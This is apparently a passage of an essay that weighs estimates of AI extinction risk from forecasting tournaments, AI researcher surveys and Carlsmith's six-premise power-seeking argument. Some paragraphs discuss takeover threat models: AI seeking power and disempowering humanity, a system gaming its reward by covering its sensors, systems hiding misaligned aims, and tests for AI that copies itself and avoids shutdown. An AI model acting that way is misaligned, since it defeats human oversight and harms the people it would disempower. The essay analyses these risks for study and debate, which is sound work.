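On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters who worried more about AI. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament. He found that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also thought 59 questions were far too many for a serious argument about any of them.

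Doubts about the pace of AI explain only part of the superforecasters' low estimate. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI could fully replace human labour. The 78 superforecasters who answered had given a median of 0.225 percent for AI extinction by 2100. On this assumption, their median rose to 1 percent, and their median for extinction by 2200 was 3 percent. The experts' median for 2100 rose from 2 to 6 percent.

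Even if superforecasters had been certain of AGI by 2070, their answers suggest they would have put the risk at only about 1 percent. They also doubted that very capable AI would kill everyone.

### Which years does the estimate cover?

Spread evenly over the years to 2100, 0.38 percent is only half of Buffon's 1 in 10,000 in any one year, but superforecasters didn't expect the risk to be even. We can get a rough idea of when they expected it by subtracting each median from the next:

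| Period | Added chance of AI extinction | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.0001% | about 1 in 8 million |
| 2031 to 2050 | about 0.03% | about 1 in 67,000 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.35% | about 1 in 14,000 |

More than nine-tenths of the risk comes after 2050, and the yearly average never reaches Buffon's threshold.

A critic and a defender can therefore use the same answers to reach opposite verdicts. The extinction risk by 2100 is far above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. The risk by 2030 is 1 in a million, which is Lewis's figure, and the risk in a single early year is well below that. The superforecasters' median for AI *catastrophe* by 2030 equals Buffon's threshold.

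The choice of period matters less with the experts' figures. Their 3 percent is about 1 in 2,600 a year even if spread evenly, and their 0.02 percent by 2030 is 1 in 5,000. Both are above every proposed threshold.

I think the right period for the superforecasters' figures depends on what the money buys. A yearly insurance premium buys protection for a year, so it makes sense to compare it with that year's risk. But if someone works out in 2026 how to make AI systems safe, the result is still useful in 2060, so the relevant risk for research is all the risk it could reduce. The period to 2100 is also about as long as one life, since a child born during the tournament would be 78 in 2100. That seems a reasonable period by Lewis's standard, and for parents to care about.

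The 2030 figure is relevant to a different decision, whether to start work on AI risk now or wait. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' medians and waited until 2030 would run only a one-in-a-million risk of extinction in the meantime. They might still regret the lost years of preparation, depending on how long the research takes. Waiting could be the better choice even if the whole risk is large enough to take seriously.

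We shouldn't put much weight on the 2030 figure exactly matching Lewis's threshold. One in a million is a round number, and forecasters probably used it to mean "extremely unlikely" rather than as a precise estimate. Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the true risks could be higher or lower.

### Sceptics and worriers, eight weeks later

In April and May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute tried again with fewer people and only one subject, AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, found through the effective altruism community and through staff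 at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

They estimated the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and they defined "existential catastrophe" more narrowly than most writers do. Their definition covered human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below 1 million, in both cases for at least a million years. A permanent tyranny over billions of reasonably productive people wouldn't count.

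The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, or about 1 in 830. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Some of those who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk, not because the sceptics had persuaded them.

The sceptics' figure is about a third of the tournament's 0.38 percent, even though it covers a slightly broader outcome. The institute had picked these people for their scepticism, so the lower figure isn't evidence that superforecasters in general had become less worried. It's more useful as a lower estimate from people who had thought about the question for weeks. It is still twelve times Buffon's threshold, which is not close to Pascalian over the period to 2100.

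Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. Both also gave a probability of about 90 percent that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many species went extinct after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

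The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. Asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, a 50 percent fall in population and very low human well-being, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance and the concerned group 40 percent.

This is a surprising amount of agreement, which makes it hard to claim that the sceptics thought AI danger was a fantasy. But it supports the argument that their estimates are too large to be Pascalian less than it might seem to, because many of the outcomes leave billions of people alive, and many would happen centuries from now, when today's work on AI safety might make no difference.

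According to Rosenberg and colleagues, many sceptics thought their own estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe were worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another said policy should be the same for a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying as for a 25 percent chance, because both were "too damn high".

The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring them closer together. One of the best candidates was METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Karger says the sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance and would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. But the researchers expected that learning whether it happened would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage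 points between the two typical participants they compared. Most of the disagreement was about things that nobody will observe by 2030.

### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. That September, the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which compares those answers with the forecasts.

Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. An accompanying article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to this and to the scores that language models reached on three standard tests:

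| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast of 2.3 percent isn't necessarily wrong if the event happens, because such events should happen about once in 43 times. Four misses in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck. But they aren't independent, since one unexpected jump in the ability of language models would have raised all the scores.

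Superforecasters also estimated that the most expensive AI training run by 2024 would cost $35 million. Alexander pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million to train, according to a leak.

Across all 38 questions, however, experts were almost exactly as accurate in their own fields as superforecasters were. One reason may be that experts were even more overoptimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

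Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a simple forecast of no change or a continued trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, which is some reason to prefer the group's 0.38 percent to any one person's guess.

The institute hoped these results would help decide whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk. The most accurate quarter weren't reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

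The 38 questions are unlikely to settle whether the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent or the experts' 3 percent is closer to the truth. To tell the two apart, we would want something like a hundred comparable dangers, of which we would expect about three to happen if the experts were right and probably none if the superforecasters were. But human extinction can happen only once, and surviving until 2100 would hardly help. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62 percent chance of surviving AI until then and the experts gave it 97 percent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

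Superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it has, and they said they would be more worried if AGI came by 2070. Correcting for the faster progress should therefore raise their risk estimate, though their conditional answers suggest it would rise to about 1 percent at most. The faster progress doesn't show whether they were wrong about how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, which may matter more.

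### Forecasts since ChatGPT

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, but Alexander reports that when the institute went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, they mostly stood by their answers. He also tried that year to guess superforecasters' updated views from Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users had raised their estimate of AI catastrophe from 6 to 15 percent since the summer of 2022. A proportional change would have raised the superforecasters' estimate from 2.13 percent to about 5 percent.

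Newer evidence comes from a panel the institute started in 2025, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

Superforecasters on the panel no longer expect slower AI progress than the experts do. In a survey from April and May 2026, which the institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year is 2047, three years before the experts' median. They also expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The experts expected this by 2030.

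AI may be improving faster than the superforecasters expected. Their median guess was that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete at that level of reliability would take a human 3.5 hours. By 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR had reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The most recent survey on catastrophe ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute publishes experts' median estimates, but not superforecasters', for an AI catastrophe with the same death toll as in the tournament. The estimates are conditional on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

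| Experts' median for AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The article gives superforecasters' estimate only for a disaster much smaller than extinction, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They put the chance of this by 2050 at 70 percent, higher than the experts' 62 percent. But someone could think industrial accidents are nearly certain without believing that AI will ever threaten humanity as a whole.

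Both of the panel's figures for 2100 are lower than the 12 percent that AI experts gave in the tournament, which didn't ask them to assume rapid progress. But if progress is rapid, the panel's experts give a higher figure for 2030 than the tournament's experts did (1 percent against 0.35 percent) and the same figure for 2050. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, so the lower figures for 2100 may reflect a different mix of respondents rather than a change of mind. In the slow scenario, where AI makes little progress by 2030, the panel's experts give 2 percent for 2100, almost the same as superforecasters did in 2022. If they also think that about 18 percent of such catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, as the superforecasters' medians implied, their estimate of AI extinction by 2100 in that scenario would be about 0.36 percent.

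## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

The reply from the numbers also relies on estimates from people who build AI systems, which tend to be higher than superforecasters' estimates. Most of these come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. Each time, the median researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance to human extinction or something comparably bad. Five percent is about thirteen times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. But the two groups answered different questions, so a researcher who said 5 percent might agree completely with the superforecasters.

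### The four surveys

In 2016, Grace and her colleagues asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" would be for humans. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100 percent probability among several outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Grace's *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods, gives the median probability for that outcome as 5 percent.

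In 2022, 738 researchers from the same two conferences took part, about 17 percent of those invited. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was again 5 percent. Grace also added two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median probability was 5 percent that future AI advances would cause this, and 10 percent that humans' *inability to control* advanced AI would cause it.

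The median for extinction through losing control of an AI should not be higher than the median for extinction from AI advances in general, because losing control is only one of the ways those advances could cause extinction. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so the answers are inconsistent as a group even though no individual contradicted themselves.

The 2023 survey was much larger, with Grace's team inviting authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. AI Impacts counts 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15 percent. The results appeared as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some respondents got a new version of the extinction question that was limited to the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent, the same as for the version without a time limit.

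The mean was much higher than the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who answered the question with no time limit. In the peer-reviewed version of the survey results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

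Grace's team ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the team invited 19,874 authors from the same six venues and got 2,052 responses (10 percent). The team analysed 1,580 of these after removing people invited by mistake. The median answer to the undated extinction question had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

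Researchers probably became more worried between the surveys, but not twice as worried, even though the median doubled. People answer questions like this in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent once slightly more than half of them say 10 or above. In 2023, the share who said 10 percent or more ranged from 41 to 51 percent across the three extinction questions, according to a passage quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. The mean for the undated question rose by only about two percentage points.

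### What the medians measure

The four questions differ in what they assume and how far ahead they look:

| What researchers estimated | Assumes that advanced AI arrives? | Deadline | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Yes | None | 5% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | No | None | 5% |
| The same outcome from inability to control AI | No | None | 10% |
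| The same outcome from AI advances | No | 100 years | 5% |

The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is their probability of AI extinction by 2100, which none of these figures measures. Suppose a researcher gives 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome, assuming that high-level machine intelligence arrives. Comparing her with the superforecasters requires three more of her estimates. Suppose she sees an 80 percent chance that such machines arrive by 2100. If they do and the outcome is extremely bad, she sees a 50 percent chance that the disaster also happens by 2100. She thinks one in five of these disasters would be extinction, while people would survive the rest in some miserable or powerless condition. Her probability of AI extinction by 2100 is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4 percent.

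That is almost exactly the superforecasters' figure. Changing her other three estimates to 95, 90 and 80 percent gives 3.4 percent, close to the figure from the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. So someone who tells Grace "5 percent" could be on either side of the tournament's main disagreement.

The surveys give some help with choosing between these assumptions. In the fourth survey, researchers put a 50 percent chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2042, so most of them would presumably think it very likely by 2100. The deadline may not matter much either, since adding one of 100 years left the median at 5 percent. (Round numbers could be hiding a difference.)

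Grace says it isn't clear how much of the probability of disaster is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the fraction is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. Headlines that describe her results as a 5 percent chance of extinction are therefore misleading.

Disempowerment may be worth including when assessing the Pascal's mugging charge, though, because it could deprive humanity of its long future just as extinction would. Even if we count only extinction, the imaginary researcher's lower figure of 0.4 percent is 40 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

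### Did worried researchers answer more often?

In each of the last three surveys, more than four-fifths of the people Grace's team invited didn't respond. If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about its future, the results will overstate how worried the field is.

Surveyors have known about this problem from the start. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints a letter sent to the hundred most cited people in AI for an earlier survey, before Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, Bostrom and Müller wrote that the answers would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". Grace's surveys have never come close to getting answers from nearly everybody.

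A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk hadn't opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested a bias towards "an alarmist perspective".

Grace thinks a large bias of this kind is unlikely. Her 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and she paid respondents so that people without strong opinions had a reason to take part. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. If the least worried researchers had been quitting because they objected to the questions, more people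 should have dropped out.

Some recipients could have guessed what the survey would ask about from the names on the invitation. In 2022, Grace sent versions of the invitation with different logos and affiliations, including that of MIRI, the AI risk group that Matthews wrote about. She saw no systematic difference in response rates, but says this was not a careful experiment.

Her best test uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent called it a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", which at most meant that it had come up in conversation a few times, the median probability given to extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent. Campaigners can't have produced that result by flooding the survey.

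Grace also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond, and those who did tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But women were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and the median estimates of extinction or disempowerment were higher among those who did. Correcting for this would raise the survey's estimates slightly.

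These tests make it hard to believe that worried people pushed the median up. They are worse at detecting researchers who stayed away because they think any survey about the future of AI is silly. Those researchers could have declined without knowing that extinction would come up, and they may differ from the respondents who had never thought about it.

In the worst case, everyone who ignored the 2023 survey would have answered exactly zero to the undated question. The median for the whole field would then be zero, but the mean would be 15 percent of 16.2 percent, or about 2.4 percent. Even under this extreme assumption, the mean is 240 times Buffon's threshold. A critic could rightly object that a mean lets a small group of very worried people determine the result.

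For comparison, Kestin and Soares surveyed a clearly self-selected audience at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey used almost the same question as Grace's undated one, and 89 people answered it both before and after the talk. Their median answer before the talk was already between 40 and 60 percent. The survey also told them to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, so selection doesn't explain the whole gap between their answers and those of AI researchers.

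The bias could also lower the estimates. Kestin and Soares point out that people who choose a career in AI may be the ones who expect its dangers to be manageable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may have too many respondents who are optimistic about their field's potential. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the fourth survey, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which Grace's team takes names. It's unclear whether including more of them would raise or lower the figures.

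### Other surveys

In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues published a larger survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Portfolio reports that only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. This can be consistent with Grace's results, because a researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something that is already happening. In Grace's fourth survey, 83 percent thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

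Grace considers the O'Donovan survey weaker than hers. She says that only 4 percent of the people invited responded, and that outsiders can't check how its authors chose whom to invite. She is judging a rival, but the response rate is a serious weakness by the standard her critics apply to her own survey.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries, including policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, to estimate how much harm AI would do over five years. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, they gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm if nobody introduces further safeguards. This figure is easy to confuse with the 10 percent median in Grace's fourth survey, but "catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths *or* more than $100 billion in financial losses. A bad enough computer failure could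 cause losses that large without killing anyone, so the figure can't support the claim that extinction is likelier than some threshold.

Researchers' attitudes seem to have hardened since Grace's team collected its latest answers. In December 2024, 34 percent of her respondents wanted faster AI progress over the next five years and 34 percent wanted slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and wanting to slow down doesn't imply any particular probability of extinction, since someone might want it because of unemployment.

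### Are AI researchers experts on extinction?

Expertise in AI doesn't make someone good at predicting the end of humanity. No AI researcher has seen a comparable event, and few have practised making long-range forecasts and checking them against what happened.

Researchers' answers are sometimes inconsistent even about AI itself. In the fourth survey, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. They gave the same chance that it would be possible to automate every *occupation* by 2098. The two events sound almost the same, and Grace's team can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

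Grace largely accepts the objection. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. But the surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. Grace argues that people have often assumed nobody in the field is, and that the public would have good reason to feel reassured if this were true. She also thinks we can't avoid guessing, because a government that decides whether to regulate AI is already betting on some view of the danger.

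Defenders of the reply from the numbers also answer that the researchers don't need to be accurate, because the argument requires only a low bound. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000, the median of 5 percent would be too high by a factor of 500. If it were Lewis's figure of 1 in a million, the median would be too high by a factor of 50,000. Forecasters can be quite inaccurate without making errors that large.

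This answer works only if the researchers know something relevant. An uninformed guess can easily be wrong by a factor of 50,000. If someone asked dentists for the chance that an exploding star will sterilise the Earth this century, many might say 1 percent because it sounds small, but their answers wouldn't put a lower bound on the real chance. Grace's best defence against selection bias makes this problem worse, because it relies on respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. She reports that people who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers, but critics suspect those people are overrepresented.

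Unlike the dentists, AI researchers know how the systems work and how quickly they have improved, so if machines more capable than people were a fantasy, researchers should be among the first to notice. Their expertise is much less useful for predicting what such machines would do to us. The surveys are therefore good evidence against the claim that informed people find the idea of AI catastrophe absurd, but weak evidence for any particular probability of it.

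Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that in the fourth survey a quarter of researchers gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more, and he concludes that "the field can't agree on anything." This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single number, but it matters less for the reply from the numbers, since 1 percent is already a hundred times Buffon's threshold. A critic of that reply could find support only among researchers who answered below 1 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that some did, with answers to the undated question in 2023 going as low as zero.

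## How low do the lowest estimates go?

The superforecasters' figure of 0.38 percent is a median, so about half of them gave a smaller figure, and some gave a far smaller one. Some forecasts in the tournament were below most of the proposed thresholds, and a few were exactly zero. People who argue that even skeptics' estimates are too large to be Pascalian often quote the 0.38 percent as though nobody credible had given a lower estimate.

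### The bottom of the tournament

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 from the tournament's superforecasters and experts. He set the zeros aside and converted the rest into yearly risks. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, his yearly figures come to:

| Nonzero forecasts | Risk per year | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.28 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 in 100 billion |
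| 5th percentile | 1.21 × 10⁻⁸ | about 1 in a million |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 37% |
| Highest | 3.19% | 92% |

The median is above 0.38 percent because it includes the experts.

Seven of the 163 forecasts were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Of the other 156, about eight were at or below the 5th percentile, which is just under 1 in a million by 2100. Including the zeros, about fifteen forecasts, or 9 percent of the total, were below Lewis's threshold.

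The share is larger among superforecasters alone, at least a tenth of whom gave a probability below 1 in 5 million. Their highest answer was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the superforecasters' 25th percentile looks the same as zero on the tournament's graph. The AI experts' 25th percentile was 0.25 percent, so a fairly sceptical expert's estimate was close to a typical superforecaster's.

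Grilo thinks the zeros are unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. By the rules of probability, no evidence can raise an estimate that starts at exactly zero. He supposes that these forecasters meant "astronomically low", which seems likely, since people often round small numbers to zero. If so, we don't know what their actual estimates were.

It's also hard to know how seriously to take the tiny figures that people did write down. A forecaster who answers 1 in 100 billion instead of 1 in a million is claiming that the event is 100,000 times less likely, and nobody has had any practice at telling those two probabilities apart. AI experts had the same trouble with extinction in the next few years, giving answers from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, according to the blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

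### Sceptics who speak in comparisons

Well-known sceptics outside the tournament often compare AI with another remote danger instead of giving a number. The software engineer Grady Booch said an AI catastrophe was as likely as all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him. If he meant that literally, his probability is far below even Monton's threshold.

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared the risk from AI to the risk of an asteroid wiping us out. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, an attendee's summary of a public debate in June 2023, says he considered the AI risk just as small because people will keep AI under control. His debating partner, Melanie Mitchell, called the risk negligible. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* later put LeCun's estimate at less than 0.01 percent,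 or less likely than an asteroid catastrophe.

Those two descriptions differ widely. Lewis's estimate for a planet-killer impact is at most about 1 in a million per century, which is a hundredth of 0.01 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports a much looser comparison that LeCun made in September 2026, when he said that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe a 4 percent chance, so someone could agree with LeCun's latest remark and still accept a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI.

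LeCun clearly thinks the danger is small, but his asteroid comparison in a debate is not an estimate of 1 in a million.

### How a careful sceptic gets to a tiny figure

In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.00002 percent, or 1 in 5 million. He was reviewing a report by Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, who had split the argument for the danger into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

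Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, also reviewed the report. The table compares their probabilities with Carlsmith's:

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act, at a feasible cost | 65% | 30% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Building systems with the right aims is much harder than building ones that only look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 0.1% |
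| Some systems with the wrong aims seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all its power | 40% | 30% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% |
| All six together | about 5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

We get the bottom row by multiplying, which for Carlsmith gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he called his 5 percent a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate".

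Garfinkel arrived at almost exactly the superforecasters' figure without giving an extreme answer to any question. He expected powerful AI to arrive later than Carlsmith expected, and thought it might be easy to select for systems that don't seek power.

Multiplication makes small disagreements large. If a sceptic gives the same probability to each of the six premises, the total depends on that probability as follows:

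| Probability of each premise | All six together | Comparable figure |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 5% | Carlsmith's estimate |
| 40% | 0.4% | Superforecasters' median |
| 22% | 1 in 10,000 | Buffon's threshold |
| 10% | 1 in a million | Lewis's threshold |
| 8% | about 1 in 4 million | Close to Thorstad's estimate |
| 0.28% | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton's threshold |

If a person gives each step a one in ten chance, which doesn't sound extreme, their overall probability is at Lewis's threshold. Getting below Monton's threshold requires much more confidence that catastrophe won't happen.

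It has become harder to give all six premises such low probabilities, though. Superforecasters now expect AGI before 2100, and companies are spending heavily to build it. Someone who fully grants the premises about feasibility and incentives has to give the other four an average probability of about 3 percent to get down to 1 in a million.

Thorstad's estimate is lower than Carlsmith's even though he thought powerful AI was more likely to arrive. Nearly all of the difference comes from two answers, 0.1 percent for the difficulty of giving AI the right aims and 0.5 percent for the spread from serious harm to total disempowerment. Carlsmith answered 40 percent to both. If we use his answers for those two and keep Thorstad's other four, the estimate becomes 0.7 percent, nearly twice the superforecasters' median.

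Only one other reviewer, who was anonymous, gave a very low estimate, of less than 1 in 100,000. The remaining ten of the twelve gave 0.4 percent or more, including Tarsney, the philosopher who wrote about stochastic dominance, at 3.5 percent, and Soares of MIRI, at over 77 percent.

Both low estimates are about AI systems that seek power for themselves. Carlsmith's premises don't cover a person using AI to build a biological weapon, so Thorstad's 1 in 5 million isn't his estimate of the total risk of human extinction from AI.

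### Thorstad's reasons

In his 2021 review, Thorstad wanted a better argument for "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will seek power because it is useful for so many goals. He also doubted that a loss of power would be permanent. He develops the first objection at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

He agrees that power helps with many goals. But money would help him with many goals too, and he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To get from "power is useful" to catastrophe, we need the much stronger claim that many AI systems would want power badly enough to disempower humanity permanently.

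People usually support this stronger claim by arguing that AI systems will have the wrong aims, but Thorstad replies that an aim can be only slightly wrong. A system that gave a little too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. He acknowledges that trained systems find silly ways to score well. One agent lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. But he thinks such cases come from simple systems that don't understand what people want.

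Modern language models understand much more. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is decent evidence that a capable AI won't misread its instructions so crudely, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if it had power, since a person can explain why robbery is wrong and still rob a bank. Thorstad acknowledges that a system with bad aims would have reason to hide them. Axios points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, but also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems can't make humanity lose control.

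A larger problem is that Thorstad's argument doesn't support an estimate as low as 0.1 percent. He concludes that the leading arguments don't establish the strong claim about power. That could be right, and the claim could still have a 10 percent chance of being true. To defend 0.1 percent, he also needs a reason to think that building safe systems will be easy.

### Does multiplying steps understate the risk?

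Carlsmith's method also has critics on the other side, who think it makes almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He imagined six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. Trump won. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore the connection between the stages, since a candidate who gets through the early ones has shown that he is strong enough to get through the later ones.

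Each step's probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened, as Carlsmith's do. If people estimate these conditional probabilities well, they can split a risk into six steps or sixty and get the same overall probability. Splitting is also often useful. titotal notes that anyone who ignored the stages would have overrated earlier candidates who led briefly and then faded, such as Herman Cain.

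But it's difficult to imagine the condition properly. Thorstad's 0.5 percent for total disempowerment applies to a world in which safe AI has turned out to be much harder to build than dangerous AI, people have deployed the dangerous kind anyway, and it is already seeking power in ways that do great harm. Someone living in that world would have learned that several of Thorstad's expectations were wrong. A 99.5 percent chance of avoiding total disempowerment there is very optimistic, even if it seems reasonable today.

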